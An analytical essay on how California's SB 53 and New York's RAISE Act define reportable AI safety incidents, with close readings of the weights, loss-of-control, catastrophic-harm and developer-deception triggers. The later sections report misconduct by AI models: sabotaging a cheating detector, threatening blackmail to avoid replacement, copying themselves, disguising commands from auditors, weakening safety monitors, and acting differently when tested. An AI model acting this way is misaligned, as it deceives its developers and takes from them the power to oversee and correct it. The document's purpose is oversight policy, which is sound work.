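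The value of an early report depends on what the state could do with it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, published in November 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no emergency response mechanism. A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already in use does not have to reduce it. Cal OES could pass news of a theft to federal agencies, which have more relevant powers, though many companies would presumably call the FBI themselves. So early reporting would help most where a company wanted to keep a theft quiet, or where several companies had suffered similar attacks without knowing about each other's.

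The arguments against the harm condition seem stronger for stolen weights than for the other triggers. Theft is a definite event, the victim usually has records of it, and the danger comes afterwards. "Loss of control" is much vaguer. Without a harm condition, it could cover every case of a coding agent deleting the wrong file, and a legislature that wanted to include harmless cases would first have to define the term.

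A legislature could also start with a harm condition and relax it as evidence came in. ARI argued that any federal version of the law should let an agency adjust which incidents companies must report, because Congress might take years to update the list. It was less worried about California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. But Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, and the main proposals to widen the definition came only after the 2026 incidents.

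### How other industries treat near misses

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025) studied the design of such systems in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They define an incident as an event that did cause harm or could have, so near misses count from the start. From a literature review they derived seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ:

- the policy goal;
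- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident;
- how far the risk has materialized;
- how the authorities enforce reporting;
- whether reporters stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

They then examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for lessons that might carry over to AI in the United States.

In this scheme, SB 53's harm condition falls under the fourth dimension, how far a risk must materialize before a report is due. A system meant to compensate victims or punish offenders can sensibly wait for harm, but waiting is hard to justify if the goal is to learn or to warn people in time. Enforcement also matters, because people are less willing to report their own near misses to an agency that may penalize them.

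American aviation handles this with separate channels. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident. They must also immediately report certain listed incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report lesser errors to a voluntary, confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

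Nuclear power relies more on mandatory reporting. Under federal rules, a plant operator must report events that could have prevented important safety systems from working, normally within 60 days. The report must cover the causes and the corrective actions, neither of which SB 53 requires.

Both industries make harmless events reportable by naming specific events, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. A fire in flight is reportable because regulators have learned from experience that such fires are dangerous. The July weights trigger also named a specific event, although regulators had far less experience to justify it.

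It is harder to show that near-miss reporting makes an industry safer. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and pilot training have also improved, and nobody compared the results with an airline system that lacked near-miss reports. Wei and Heim's case studies can show that such systems are workable and which design problems they face, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. Wei and Heim aimed only to clarify when particular designs might suit AI.

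The comparison between aviation and AI also has limits. Aircraft of the same type fly for decades, so a lesson about a faulty valve stays useful for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a lesson about one model's behavior may not apply to its successor. This is less of a problem for stolen weights, where the lessons concern passwords, staff and servers. For near misses caused by a model's own behavior, an agency would need to read reports quickly and expect some to be out of date by the time a pattern emerges.

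### The European Union's list

While California was rewriting its definition, the European Union had just published a different one in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). Companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

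Companies that sign the chapter promise to report "serious incidents" involving their models to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on what has happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights;
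- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

Most of this list also depends on realized harm, so the EU did not adopt general near-miss reporting. The Code calls for relevant data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. It covers a wider range of harms than California's law does. Serious property damage counts even below $1 billion, and harm to health includes mental health.

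The important difference is the five-day entry for cybersecurity breaches. The Code treats the loss of the weights as a serious incident in itself, whether a person steals them or the model copies itself out. The word "serious" would probably exclude BSA's clerical error. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists only harms, which is evidently why the Code mentions stolen weights separately.

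OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules, according to the Public Press. SB 53 as enacted allows this only for federal rules. A company that has signed the EU's safety chapter and then loses its model weights must notify the AI Office within five days, but it need not tell Cal OES unless somebody is hurt.

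## The three triggers that require harm

The three triggers that require realized harm take up fewer than 50 words in each statute, California's and New York's (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). Neither legislature defined the hardest terms, which are "unauthorized", "loss of control" and "materialization". A developer that has to decide within days whether to report an event must therefore interpret them on its own.

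### Stolen or altered weights

The weights trigger covers accessing, changing or copying out a frontier model's weights. Any one of these is enough, so an intruder who reads the weights without copying them satisfies this part of the trigger. Using the model does not count, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The trigger therefore does not apply if a criminal breaks into a customer's account or uses prompts to get around the model's safeguards, even if somebody dies as a result.

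The act must also be unauthorized. The statutes don't specify whose authorization matters, but it is presumably the developer's. An outside hacker clearly lacks authorization, but employees are harder to classify because many of them have legitimate access. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", so the legislature evidently thought that insiders could act without authorization. For example, an engineer who is allowed to inspect the weights probably isn't allowed to copy them to a drive at home.

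The outcome is less clear if she uses her ordinary access for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a federal computer-crime law, the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he misused a database he was entitled to search. A developer could make the same argument about SB 53, although the ruling does not bind courts interpreting that law.

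If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, downloading them is authorized, so injuries that result from the download do not meet the trigger.

A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would seem to satisfy the trigger, provided somebody was later hurt, because the text does not require a human intruder. The glossary of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, likewise counts a transfer "by the model itself" as exfiltration.

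The unauthorized act must be one "that results in death or bodily injury". In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted similar words in a drug statute by asking whether the victim would have died without the drug. If a California court took the same approach, a developer would have to ask whether the victim would have escaped injury without the unauthorized act. That can be hard to answer. For example, if a gang used a stolen model to plan a poisoning, but a freely available model would have produced much the same plan, the theft may have made no difference. The legislature probably wanted a stricter link for weights, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses a looser test, under which the developer's activity need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

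The model need not play any part in the injury, because the harm condition applies to the theft of the weights and not to the use of the model. If burglars injure a guard while stealing a server that holds the weights, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury, and the developer would have to report it. The developer would have nothing to report yet if the burglars injured no one and sold the weights to a terrorist group. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this result.

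The bigger practical problem is delay. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, and the developer notices within a week. In October, a cyberattack on a hospital abroad injures a patient. In December, police find the stolen model on an attacker's computer, and in January they tell the developer. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident" (as reproduced by Counsel Stack). There was no such incident to discover in March, because nobody had been hurt. There was one by October, but even if the developer read about the attack, it had no reason to connect it with its model. The deadline most plausibly starts in January, ten months after the theft.

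"Discovering" also doesn't specify how sure the developer must be. If the police say only that the attacker probably used the stolen model, the developer could argue that it merely suspects an incident and hasn't discovered one, and wait for proof that may never come. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the deadline starts once the developer has learned enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Companies that sign the EU's safety chapter must report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved.

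SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to look for injuries after a theft. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the state can fine them for breaking those frameworks. So how much a company must do to track stolen copies of its models depends on what its framework promises. The EU Code is more specific. Signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents involving their models.

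The report form also fits these cases badly because it calls for "the date" of the incident. In the example, that could be March or October, so a sensible developer would give both.

### What counts as loss of control

The loss-of-control trigger raises the same questions about causation and discovery, but its main difficulty is that neither statute defines "loss of control". California's findings, in the text from AGORA, suggest that the term means an extreme event, since they list it with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as an example of catastrophic risk. But the trigger requires only one injury, which points to something more ordinary.

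Researchers do not agree on a definition of loss of control either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions from governance documents, research papers and other safety-critical industries, and found no common one that policymakers could readily apply. It mentions SB 53 among the laws that now use the term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also says the term has no generally agreed meaning yet.

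The choice of definition matters most for small incidents. Suppose a hospital reorders medicines with an agent, a program that is built on a frontier model and carries out tasks by itself. Staff have told it not to change doses, but it changes one, and a patient faints and cuts her head. A nurse notices and switches the agent off within minutes.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. The narrowest one in the table is from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce. One of the broadest is from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a research paper on autonomous agents. The last row gives the definition in a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as quoted by Stix and colleagues.

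| Source | What the definition requires | Does the hospital case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Probably, because staff could not reliably direct it |
| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees, by how severe the event is and how hard it is to stop | Only as a "deviation", the lowest degree |
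| *The Missing Boundary* | An action outside the operator's limits has an observable effect that no safeguard stops | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of behavior, including acting contrary to instructions | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately exclude the hospital case from the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. They distinguish loss of control from the unintended behavior of current systems, which they discuss in a separate section on reliability. Their 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that phrase. Gruetzemacher adopted the 2026 wording because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks.

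These writers wanted to describe scenarios that governments should prepare for, rather than tell a company what to report. If the trigger had this meaning, it would apply mostly to events so large that the catastrophic-harm trigger would probably cover them too. It would also be strange to add that one bodily injury is enough.

The three degrees of loss of control in the *Playbook* raise a similar problem. The lowest is a "deviation". Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for severity and persistence, and set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, a figure they took from a federal assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Above that are "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction and so could never be reported. An event that injures one person would nearly always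 be a deviation. Stix and colleagues call a deviation a degree of loss of control, but they also worry about false alarms over events that "fall short", so it is unclear whether they think a deviation counts as loss of control. If it doesn't, the loss-of-control trigger would start at a higher level of damage than the catastrophic-harm trigger.

The EU Code's wording is much broader. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it not to change anything. They conclude that the EU definition would cover the episode, but the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition would not, because people easily regained control.

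But the EU definition may be too broad for SB 53. Suppose the hospital had allowed its agent to set doses, and the agent chose a bad one. That could be called a human failure to "reliably direct" the model, but so could almost any mistake. On that reading, the trigger would cover every injury from a faulty answer, and a legislature that wanted such a rule would presumably have written it more plainly. The vagueness matters less in the Code, which uses the definition to identify risks for companies to assess. Its list of reportable incidents does not depend on the term.

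*The Missing Boundary* draws this line more clearly. At each time *t*, its authors compare the agent's action *a*ₜ with the set of actions that the operator has authorized in the current state of the environment, *s*ₜ. Control is lost if three things are true at some *t*:

- *a*ₜ is outside the authorized set;
- the change that it makes, Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), is not empty, so something observable happens outside the model;
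- no safeguard interrupts that change.

Under this definition, an agent has not escaped control if it only considers a forbidden action, or tries one and fails. An agent that changes a dose against instructions has escaped control, but one that had permission to choose the dose and chose badly has not. A developer can apply this test from its records without guessing at the model's intentions. The definition alone would cover many trivial events, such as an agent editing the wrong file, but SB 53 also requires an injury, which would exclude nearly all of them.

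Ordinary usage also favors a fairly broad meaning of "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can refer to an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path, and in road safety to a car turning away from the path its driver intended. A driver who skids for two seconds has lost control, even if she recovers. The model also doesn't have to do anything cunning, because the trigger uses the word "loss", which is more neutral than "evading", the word used in the definition of catastrophic risk.

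The statutes also do not specify whose control matters. The developer's loss of control can't be enough, or every theft of weights would count and the weights trigger would add almost nothing. If a stolen model follows the thief's orders, the thief has it under control. The most sensible reading is probably that a model has acted outside the limits set by whoever was legitimately running it, and that nobody stopped it in time. But a company could defend a narrower reading, and SB 53 does not expressly empower Cal OES to define the term. The RAISE Act has a section headed "Rulemaking authority", so New York may be able to clarify the term by regulation.

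### Two readings of "materialization"

The catastrophic-harm trigger covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is hard to decide when such a risk has materialized.

Under a threshold reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the catastrophe itself occurs, meaning that more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured or property damage exceeds $1 billion. Under an any-harm reading, it materializes when the dangerous event occurs, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen that a model helped to make. Any resulting harm then makes the incident reportable, even if luck or good policing keeps the harm small.

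The threshold reading is grammatically more natural. The statute defines a risk *that* a certain amount of harm will occur, and in ordinary English such a risk materializes when that harm occurs. The risk of a dam bursting does not materialize when a crack appears. The EU Code uses the verb the same way, defining a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialized but did not. In the neighboring triggers, the California legislature wrote "death or bodily injury" where it wanted a low threshold, so it would be surprising if it had chosen a term defined with such large numbers and intended any small harm to be enough.

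The any-harm reading relies on the first three words, "harm resulting from", which imply that the harm is separate from the materialization and follows from it. If the materialization already consisted of more than 50 casualties, it would be odd to ask what harm resulted from it. People also sometimes say that a risk has materialized before the worst has happened. For instance, Bengio and colleagues write that some AI risks "are already materialising, with documented harms".

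The law's purpose also supports the any-harm reading. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its aims, one of which is to inform the authorities promptly. On the threshold reading, a developer that learns its model is helping with an attack in progress has no duty to report under this trigger until the 51st person is dead or seriously injured. By then the authorities will know about the attack, although they may not know that a model was involved.

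Even under the any-harm reading, not every small crime by an unsupervised model counts. If an agent swindles someone out of $500, that is theft by false pretense and it causes harm, but it would not plausibly be the materialization of a billion-dollar risk. The event must have carried a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. A developer would therefore have to estimate how much worse the event could have been, which is the sort of judgment that SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill required.

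The word "foreseeable" creates a further difficulty on either reading. If a model caused a disaster in a way that no reasonable person could have predicted, the risk was not foreseeable, so by definition it was not a catastrophic risk. Read strictly, the trigger would exclude the disasters that officials would find hardest to understand without a report. A court might avoid this by asking only whether the general type of event was foreseeable.

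No official guidance appears to settle which reading is correct. Cal OES's reporting page quotes the provision on internal-use summaries and links to the bill, but does not interpret the triggers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the trigger in its September 2025 analysis without explaining it. The analysis described catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which is compatible with both readings. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comment only on which models and companies the law should cover.

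A court that followed the wording closely would probably adopt the threshold reading, though the any-harm reading would make the law more useful. Acting on the any-harm reading is safer for developers, because a large developer that wrongly fails to report risks a fine, while SB 53 sets no penalty for honestly reporting an event that turns out not to qualify.

### Degrees of injury and the 24-hour rule

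Both laws use three terms for injury. The weights and loss-of-control triggers require "bodily injury", with no minimum severity, so one minor injury is enough. The definition of catastrophic risk counts only "serious injury". The 24-hour rule applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury".

Neither statute defines these terms. A federal criminal law on product tampering counts even a temporary bruise as "bodily injury", while New York's Penal Law reserves "serious physical injury" for injuries that create a substantial risk of death or do lasting damage. These definitions do not govern reports about AI, but they show how much such terms can differ.

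The words "bodily" and "physical" seem to exclude psychological harm, but "serious injury" might include it, because the drafters added "physical" in one place and left it out in the other. If it does, a model that drove 60 people into severe mental illness could meet the casualty threshold for a catastrophe without causing any bodily injury.

The 24-hour rule applies only once an event is a critical safety incident, so it fits awkwardly with triggers that already require injury. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and announces that he will use them to attack a water system the next day. This clearly warrants an urgent warning, but SB 53 does not require one because nobody has been hurt yet. If his first attempt gives one person a stomach ache and he is about to try again, the developer must give a warning within 24 hours.

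The drafters probably wrote the rule for the July 2025 definition, under which the theft alone was reportable, and kept it when they added the harm condition. The words "results in" and "causing" leave little room to argue that an incident must be reportable before anyone is hurt because the rule would otherwise be pointless. Even with the harm condition, the rule has some use, because it covers ongoing attacks and could apply to a cyberattack that has destroyed more than $1 billion in property and now threatens lives.

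### Four hypothetical cases

*Stolen weights with no victim.* An outsider copies the weights of a frontier model, and there is no sign that anyone has used them. The developer does not have to report the theft under the weights trigger or the loss-of-control trigger, because it has not resulted in death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-harm trigger does not apply on either reading, because its definition requires the model itself to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack, and here only the thief has acted. The answer could differ if the model had copied itself out, because it would then have evaded its developer's control. On the any-harm reading, even the cost of cleaning up might then count as harm, if the escape had carried a foreseeable risk of catastrophe.

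In a hypothetical case, an AI agent acting without human supervision attacks a logistics company and destroys its data, causing $900 million in damage but hurting no one. The loss-of-control trigger does not apply, however complete the loss of control, because it does not cover property damage. On the threshold reading, the catastrophic-harm trigger does not apply either, because the damage is $100 million short of the $1 billion threshold. On the any-harm reading, the developer must report the attack, and it would struggle to deny that the attack had risked costing more than $1 billion.

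The total may be open to dispute. The statutes count "damage to, or loss of, property", and it is doubtful whether this includes sales the company lost while its systems were down. If a later estimate raised the recorded damage above $1 billion, the developer would have to report then, possibly months after the attack. Under the EU Code, the company would have had to report such a serious cyberattack within five days, whatever it cost.

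*A model-assisted weapon attack, stopped after three deaths.* A chatbot gives a man expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and the police arrest him after he kills three people. The weights trigger does not apply because he used the developer's own service. The model did what he asked, so on most definitions nobody lost control of it. One could argue that the developer did if the model broke the developer's rules by helping him.

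The two readings differ most on the remaining trigger, catastrophic harm. On the any-harm reading, the developer clearly has to report, because a model helped someone release a chemical weapon and people died. On the threshold reading, the developer has no duty to report unless at least 48 survivors were seriously injured, which is possible because chemical attacks often injure many more people than they kill. On either reading, the developer could also argue that the risk did not count because the same information was available in a textbook.

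*One person slightly injured by a model outside its operator's control.* A warehouse uses an agent built on a frontier model to steer its carts. The agent ignores a command to stop, and a cart bruises a worker's leg before a supervisor cuts the power. A bruise is a bodily injury, so whether the incident must be reported depends on the meaning of loss of control. Cutting the power took almost no effort, so this was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition. It was one under the EU Code's definition or that of *The Missing Boundary*, and the developer would have 15 days to report it to Cal OES. On the threshold reading, the same developer would not have to report the nerve agent or the $900 million cyberattack.

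In practice, the developer may never learn what happened to the worker. The warehouse company was running the agent, and SB 53 does not require it to tell the developer or the state, though the worker could report the incident through Cal OES's public portal.

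## The trigger for models that deceive their developers

A model can mislead its own developer without injuring anyone or damaging anything, and only the deception trigger is aimed at such events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that a clause like this decides whether an event is reportable at all before it has done harm. The trigger applies only if five conditions all hold:

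1. the model uses deceptive techniques;
2. it uses them against its developer;
3. it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
4. this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior;
5. the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Whether deception requires intent

Suppose a coding agent tells its developer that it ran every safety check, but it skipped two. It may have hidden the omission to avoid being told to run them, or it may have made the claim only because such reports usually include one. The false report looks the same in both cases, and neither statute defines "deceptive techniques".

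Many researchers define deception without requiring intent. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count as deception any behavior that systematically produces false beliefs and serves some end other than telling the truth. This includes both habits learned in training and deliberate strategy, because a developer who acts on a false belief makes a mistake either way. They concede that it is often unclear which has occurred. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, takes its definition from the study of animal signals and requires a false belief that benefits the deceiver. By that standard, a hoverfly that looks like a wasp deceives birds without intending to.

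*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) favors a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues because researchers can apply it by observing behavior, without making claims about mental states. The definition includes intention, but in a functional sense. Roughly, a system intended a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did if the result had been certain anyway.

The statutory phrase "uses deceptive techniques ... to subvert" suggests some kind of purpose, so an honest mistake probably doesn't qualify. But a court is unlikely to require proof of a conscious mind, since no developer could supply it and the trigger would never apply. The functional approach is a workable middle course. To test for it, a developer could compare the agent's report with the log of what the agent did, then run the same task many times with the check removed. If the false reports disappear,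 their function was probably to get past the check.

The developer could also read the model's written reasoning, although this may not reflect what produced the behavior. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the 2026 incidents, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. In that study, saying that a model "believed" something means only that the thought appeared in its reasoning text.

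### Deceiving the developer and not somebody else

Lying to a customer or a stranger does not satisfy this trigger. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, agents invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. That deception would not count, because the agents were trying to fool the maintainer rather than their developer.

Duan and colleagues argue that deceiving the developer is a distinct risk because it undermines the developer's ability to find and fix every other risk. Developers train models, design the tests and decide when to release them. Regulators and customers mostly depend on what developers tell them, so a developer's false belief about its model spreads to them too.

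Companies increasingly use other models to monitor their agents, and the condition is harder to apply when an agent deceives one of these monitors without misleading any person. This should probably count as deceiving the developer, because the monitor checks the agent on the developer's behalf. Otherwise, a model could get past every automated check and the trigger would not apply, simply because no employee had looked.

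The trigger is harder to apply when a model deceives an outside evaluator. If a model fools a government tester, who passes the wrong result to the developer, the model has misled the developer only indirectly. Duan and colleagues treat regulators and external evaluators as possible targets of the same behavior, but the statutes mention only the frontier developer. To decide either case, the developer needs to establish who received the false information and who relied on it.

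### Which controls the deception must subvert

The model must also use the deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. An invented citation in a research summary may mislead the developer's staff, but it normally doesn't get around either one. The developer should be able to identify the particular safeguard the model was trying to get past.

Duan and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might deceive its developer. It might comply with its training only during training, so that its earlier preferences survive. It might game an evaluation, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Or it might evade monitoring when in use. Evading monitoring plainly fits the statute, but whether the other two do depends on how broadly one reads "controls or monitoring".

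On a narrow reading, controls are things like access permissions and shutdown commands, and monitoring means watching a system while it runs. A broader reading would also include training, which developers use to control a model's behavior, and safety tests, which they use to check the result. The broader reading suits the law's purpose better, since a model that hides a dangerous skill in a test has defeated one of the main safeguards. But a company could argue that the drafters knew a wider phrase and did not use it here, because elsewhere SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires large developers to address models "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

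The model's attempt at subversion probably does not have to succeed. The words "to subvert" describe the purpose of the deception, so a failed attempt to disable a monitor could count if the other conditions hold.

### The exclusion for tests that provoke deception

Developers regularly try to make their models deceive them. They may instruct a model to underperform to see whether their tests detect it, or build a "honeypot", a scenario in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code to the location intended for the new version. It also cited a test in which Anthropic told its Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail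 him.

Without an exclusion, results like these might be reportable. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a study, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which researchers told models how to cheat on coding tasks and let them learn to do so in real training environments. When asked to write a program to detect such cheating, the model in the main experiment tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of trials. If each attempt were a critical safety incident, 1,000 trials would produce about 120 reports of something the researchers had set out to look for. A company that never ran the experiment would have nothing to report and would look safer. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid penalizing companies for testing, although the committee did not explain the exclusion in its analysis.

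The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The behavior is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. If a model does this unprompted during training, in internal use or in a test of something else, the exclusion does not apply.

This matters because AI companies discover much of the misconduct by their models before release. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) collected 22 incidents, and only one of them involved a deployed system. Evaluations accounted for 12 and internal tests for six, while the other three happened when training or evaluation runs reached public services. Not all of them involved deception, but an exemption for all testing and training would have excluded nearly all of them.

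The exclusion's wording does not cover behavior found in July 2026 in an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack, because nobody had designed the test to make them falsify records. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts. According to Hochberg, they considered ways to doctor the record and disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

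Other conditions are more doubtful. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, and the agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning. They apparently tried to fool an audit that did not exist while leaving a readable account of the attempt. (The same agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and whether that breach met the trigger is a separate question.)

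In a case from Anthropic, a model kept writing routine output in a shared notebook but declined to pursue the research objective, and nobody noticed for three days. No test had provoked this either. But silently failing to do a task may not be a deceptive "technique", and it is unclear what control the model subverted. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the refusal "covert in effect" and note that Anthropic treated it as a process failure, not as misconduct. Controls are more directly at issue in a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work.

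Some tests are hard to classify. Suppose a developer builds a scenario to see whether a model will blackmail someone, and the model also deletes the log of its messages. Strictly, the exclusion doesn't cover the deletion, because the developer designed the test to elicit blackmail. The developer might reply that it was looking for any misbehavior. That would be convincing for some open-ended tests, but accepting it every time would extend the exclusion to nearly all safety testing. The best evidence of what the developer was looking for would be a test plan, written beforehand, that lists the behaviors it hoped to provoke.

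The exclusion also applies no matter how alarming the result is. If a honeypot test shows that a model reliably disables its monitor and lies about it, the developer does not have to report the finding under this trigger. At most, a large developer might have to mention it in its general risk summaries.

Provoked deception may also poorly predict what a model does at other times. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention a set of 20 runs in which a Gemini model considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test 12 times. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a honeypot could pass every test of deception and still deceive its developer elsewhere. Unprompted cases are therefore especially informative, and they are the ones that the exclusion leaves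 reportable.

### What demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The last condition is that the deception must show a greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the statute defines. The September 2025 amendments added this condition, and it is the hardest to apply.

Like SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill, the statutes set no baseline for the increase. The word "demonstrates" suggests that evidence of a greater risk than the developer had assumed is enough, as it was under the original RAISE bill. The natural baseline would then be the developer's own latest risk assessment. Oddly, a developer that had already rated its model as highly deceptive might learn nothing new from an incident and so have nothing to report, while one that had underestimated the risk would have to report the same conduct.

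The statutes also set no minimum for a "material" increase. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, then raises it to 1 in 10,000 after finding that its model lied. The risk is ten times higher, but it has risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a California court followed this approach, even a small rise in the chance of mass deaths might be material. But few developers could defend such precise estimates.

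For the deception trigger, SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion only define the disaster whose probability the developer has to estimate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tried out reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, describes these thresholds as clear trigger points, and that is true when people are counting deaths after a disaster.

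In practice, a developer would need evidence that the model has, or could have, the ability to contribute to a catastrophe, and that the deception weakens a safeguard that had made the catastrophe seem unlikely. A model that deliberately failed a test of whether it could help make a pathogen would be a good candidate for a reportable incident. The exclusion would not apply, because the developer designed that test to measure biological skill. If the model can give expert help and the developer was about to release it without extra safeguards, the risk is clearly greater than the developer had believed. This example still depends on the broader reading, under which a safety test is a form of control or monitoring.

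At the other extreme, a coding agent that conceals two skipped software tests has deceived its developer to get past a control, but it is hard to see how that could kill 50 people. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the lie is just a bug to fix or a symptom of something worse. A researcher might suspect the latter because, in Anthropic's training study, cheating on coding tasks led to sabotage in another setting. Standard safety training then made the models behave well in chat-like evaluations, but they remained misaligned when working as agents.

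The phrase "in a manner" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the way the model deceived the developer must itself demonstrate the danger, for instance because the model invented a method that would defeat all the company's monitors. A crude lie by a very dangerous model might then not meet the condition. A looser reading, which seems more sensible, would consider everything the developer learned from the incident.

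The developer makes all these judgments first. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how one AI company handles incidents. Employees report them on an internal chat platform, staff weigh several factors to decide how intensively to investigate, and dedicated safety and security teams examine the moderately severe alerts. Everyone in this process works for the company, and Cal OES's reporting page gives them no guidance. The attorney general could dispute a developer's conclusion in court, but only after learning of the incident.

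In September 2025 CalChamber and other industry groups complained that SB 53's whistleblower provisions used inherently subjective terms, such as a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The complaint applies at least as well to the deception trigger. Subjective terms can also help a company by leaving it room not to report, which it may want because a report under this trigger would amount to admitting that its earlier risk assessment was too low. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

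### Why this trigger requires no harm

Nobody appears to have explained publicly why the deception trigger doesn't require harm. One likely reason is that a harm requirement would have made it almost redundant. If a model deceived its developer and someone was hurt as a result, the loss-of-control trigger would usually apply anyway. The governor's working group had also warned that capable systems might develop deceptive behaviors that get around oversight, and that oversight therefore mattered in internal testing too. The Assembly committee quoted this passage when it explained the summaries of internal-use risks.

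California exempted harmless thefts of model weights from reporting but not harmless deception, and a general principle about early warning does not explain this choice very well. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen weights fit this description better than deception does, since a developer can usually shut down or retrain a deceptive model that it still holds. Gomez and colleagues also include the theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of developer control among the events that warrant immediate escalation. Perhaps California's drafters thought that the risk condition already excluded trivial reports of deception.

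The risk condition may in practice narrow the trigger nearly as much as a harm condition would have. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents, mostly from 2026, and concluded that nearly all appeared to fall outside the deception trigger, although they left the legal question to a separate analysis. The risk condition is only part of the reason, because in several cases the agents had deceived outsiders or nobody at all. But none of the unprompted findings described above clearly satisfies the risk condition either.

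The risk condition still differs from a harm condition because it makes the most dangerous deceptions reportable even if they cause no harm. It also gives developers much more discretion. When a model hides its commands from an imagined auditor, for example, a cautious company might report it, but a reluctant one could defend a decision not to. If so, the number of reports Cal OES receives under this trigger will depend partly on how companies read the law.

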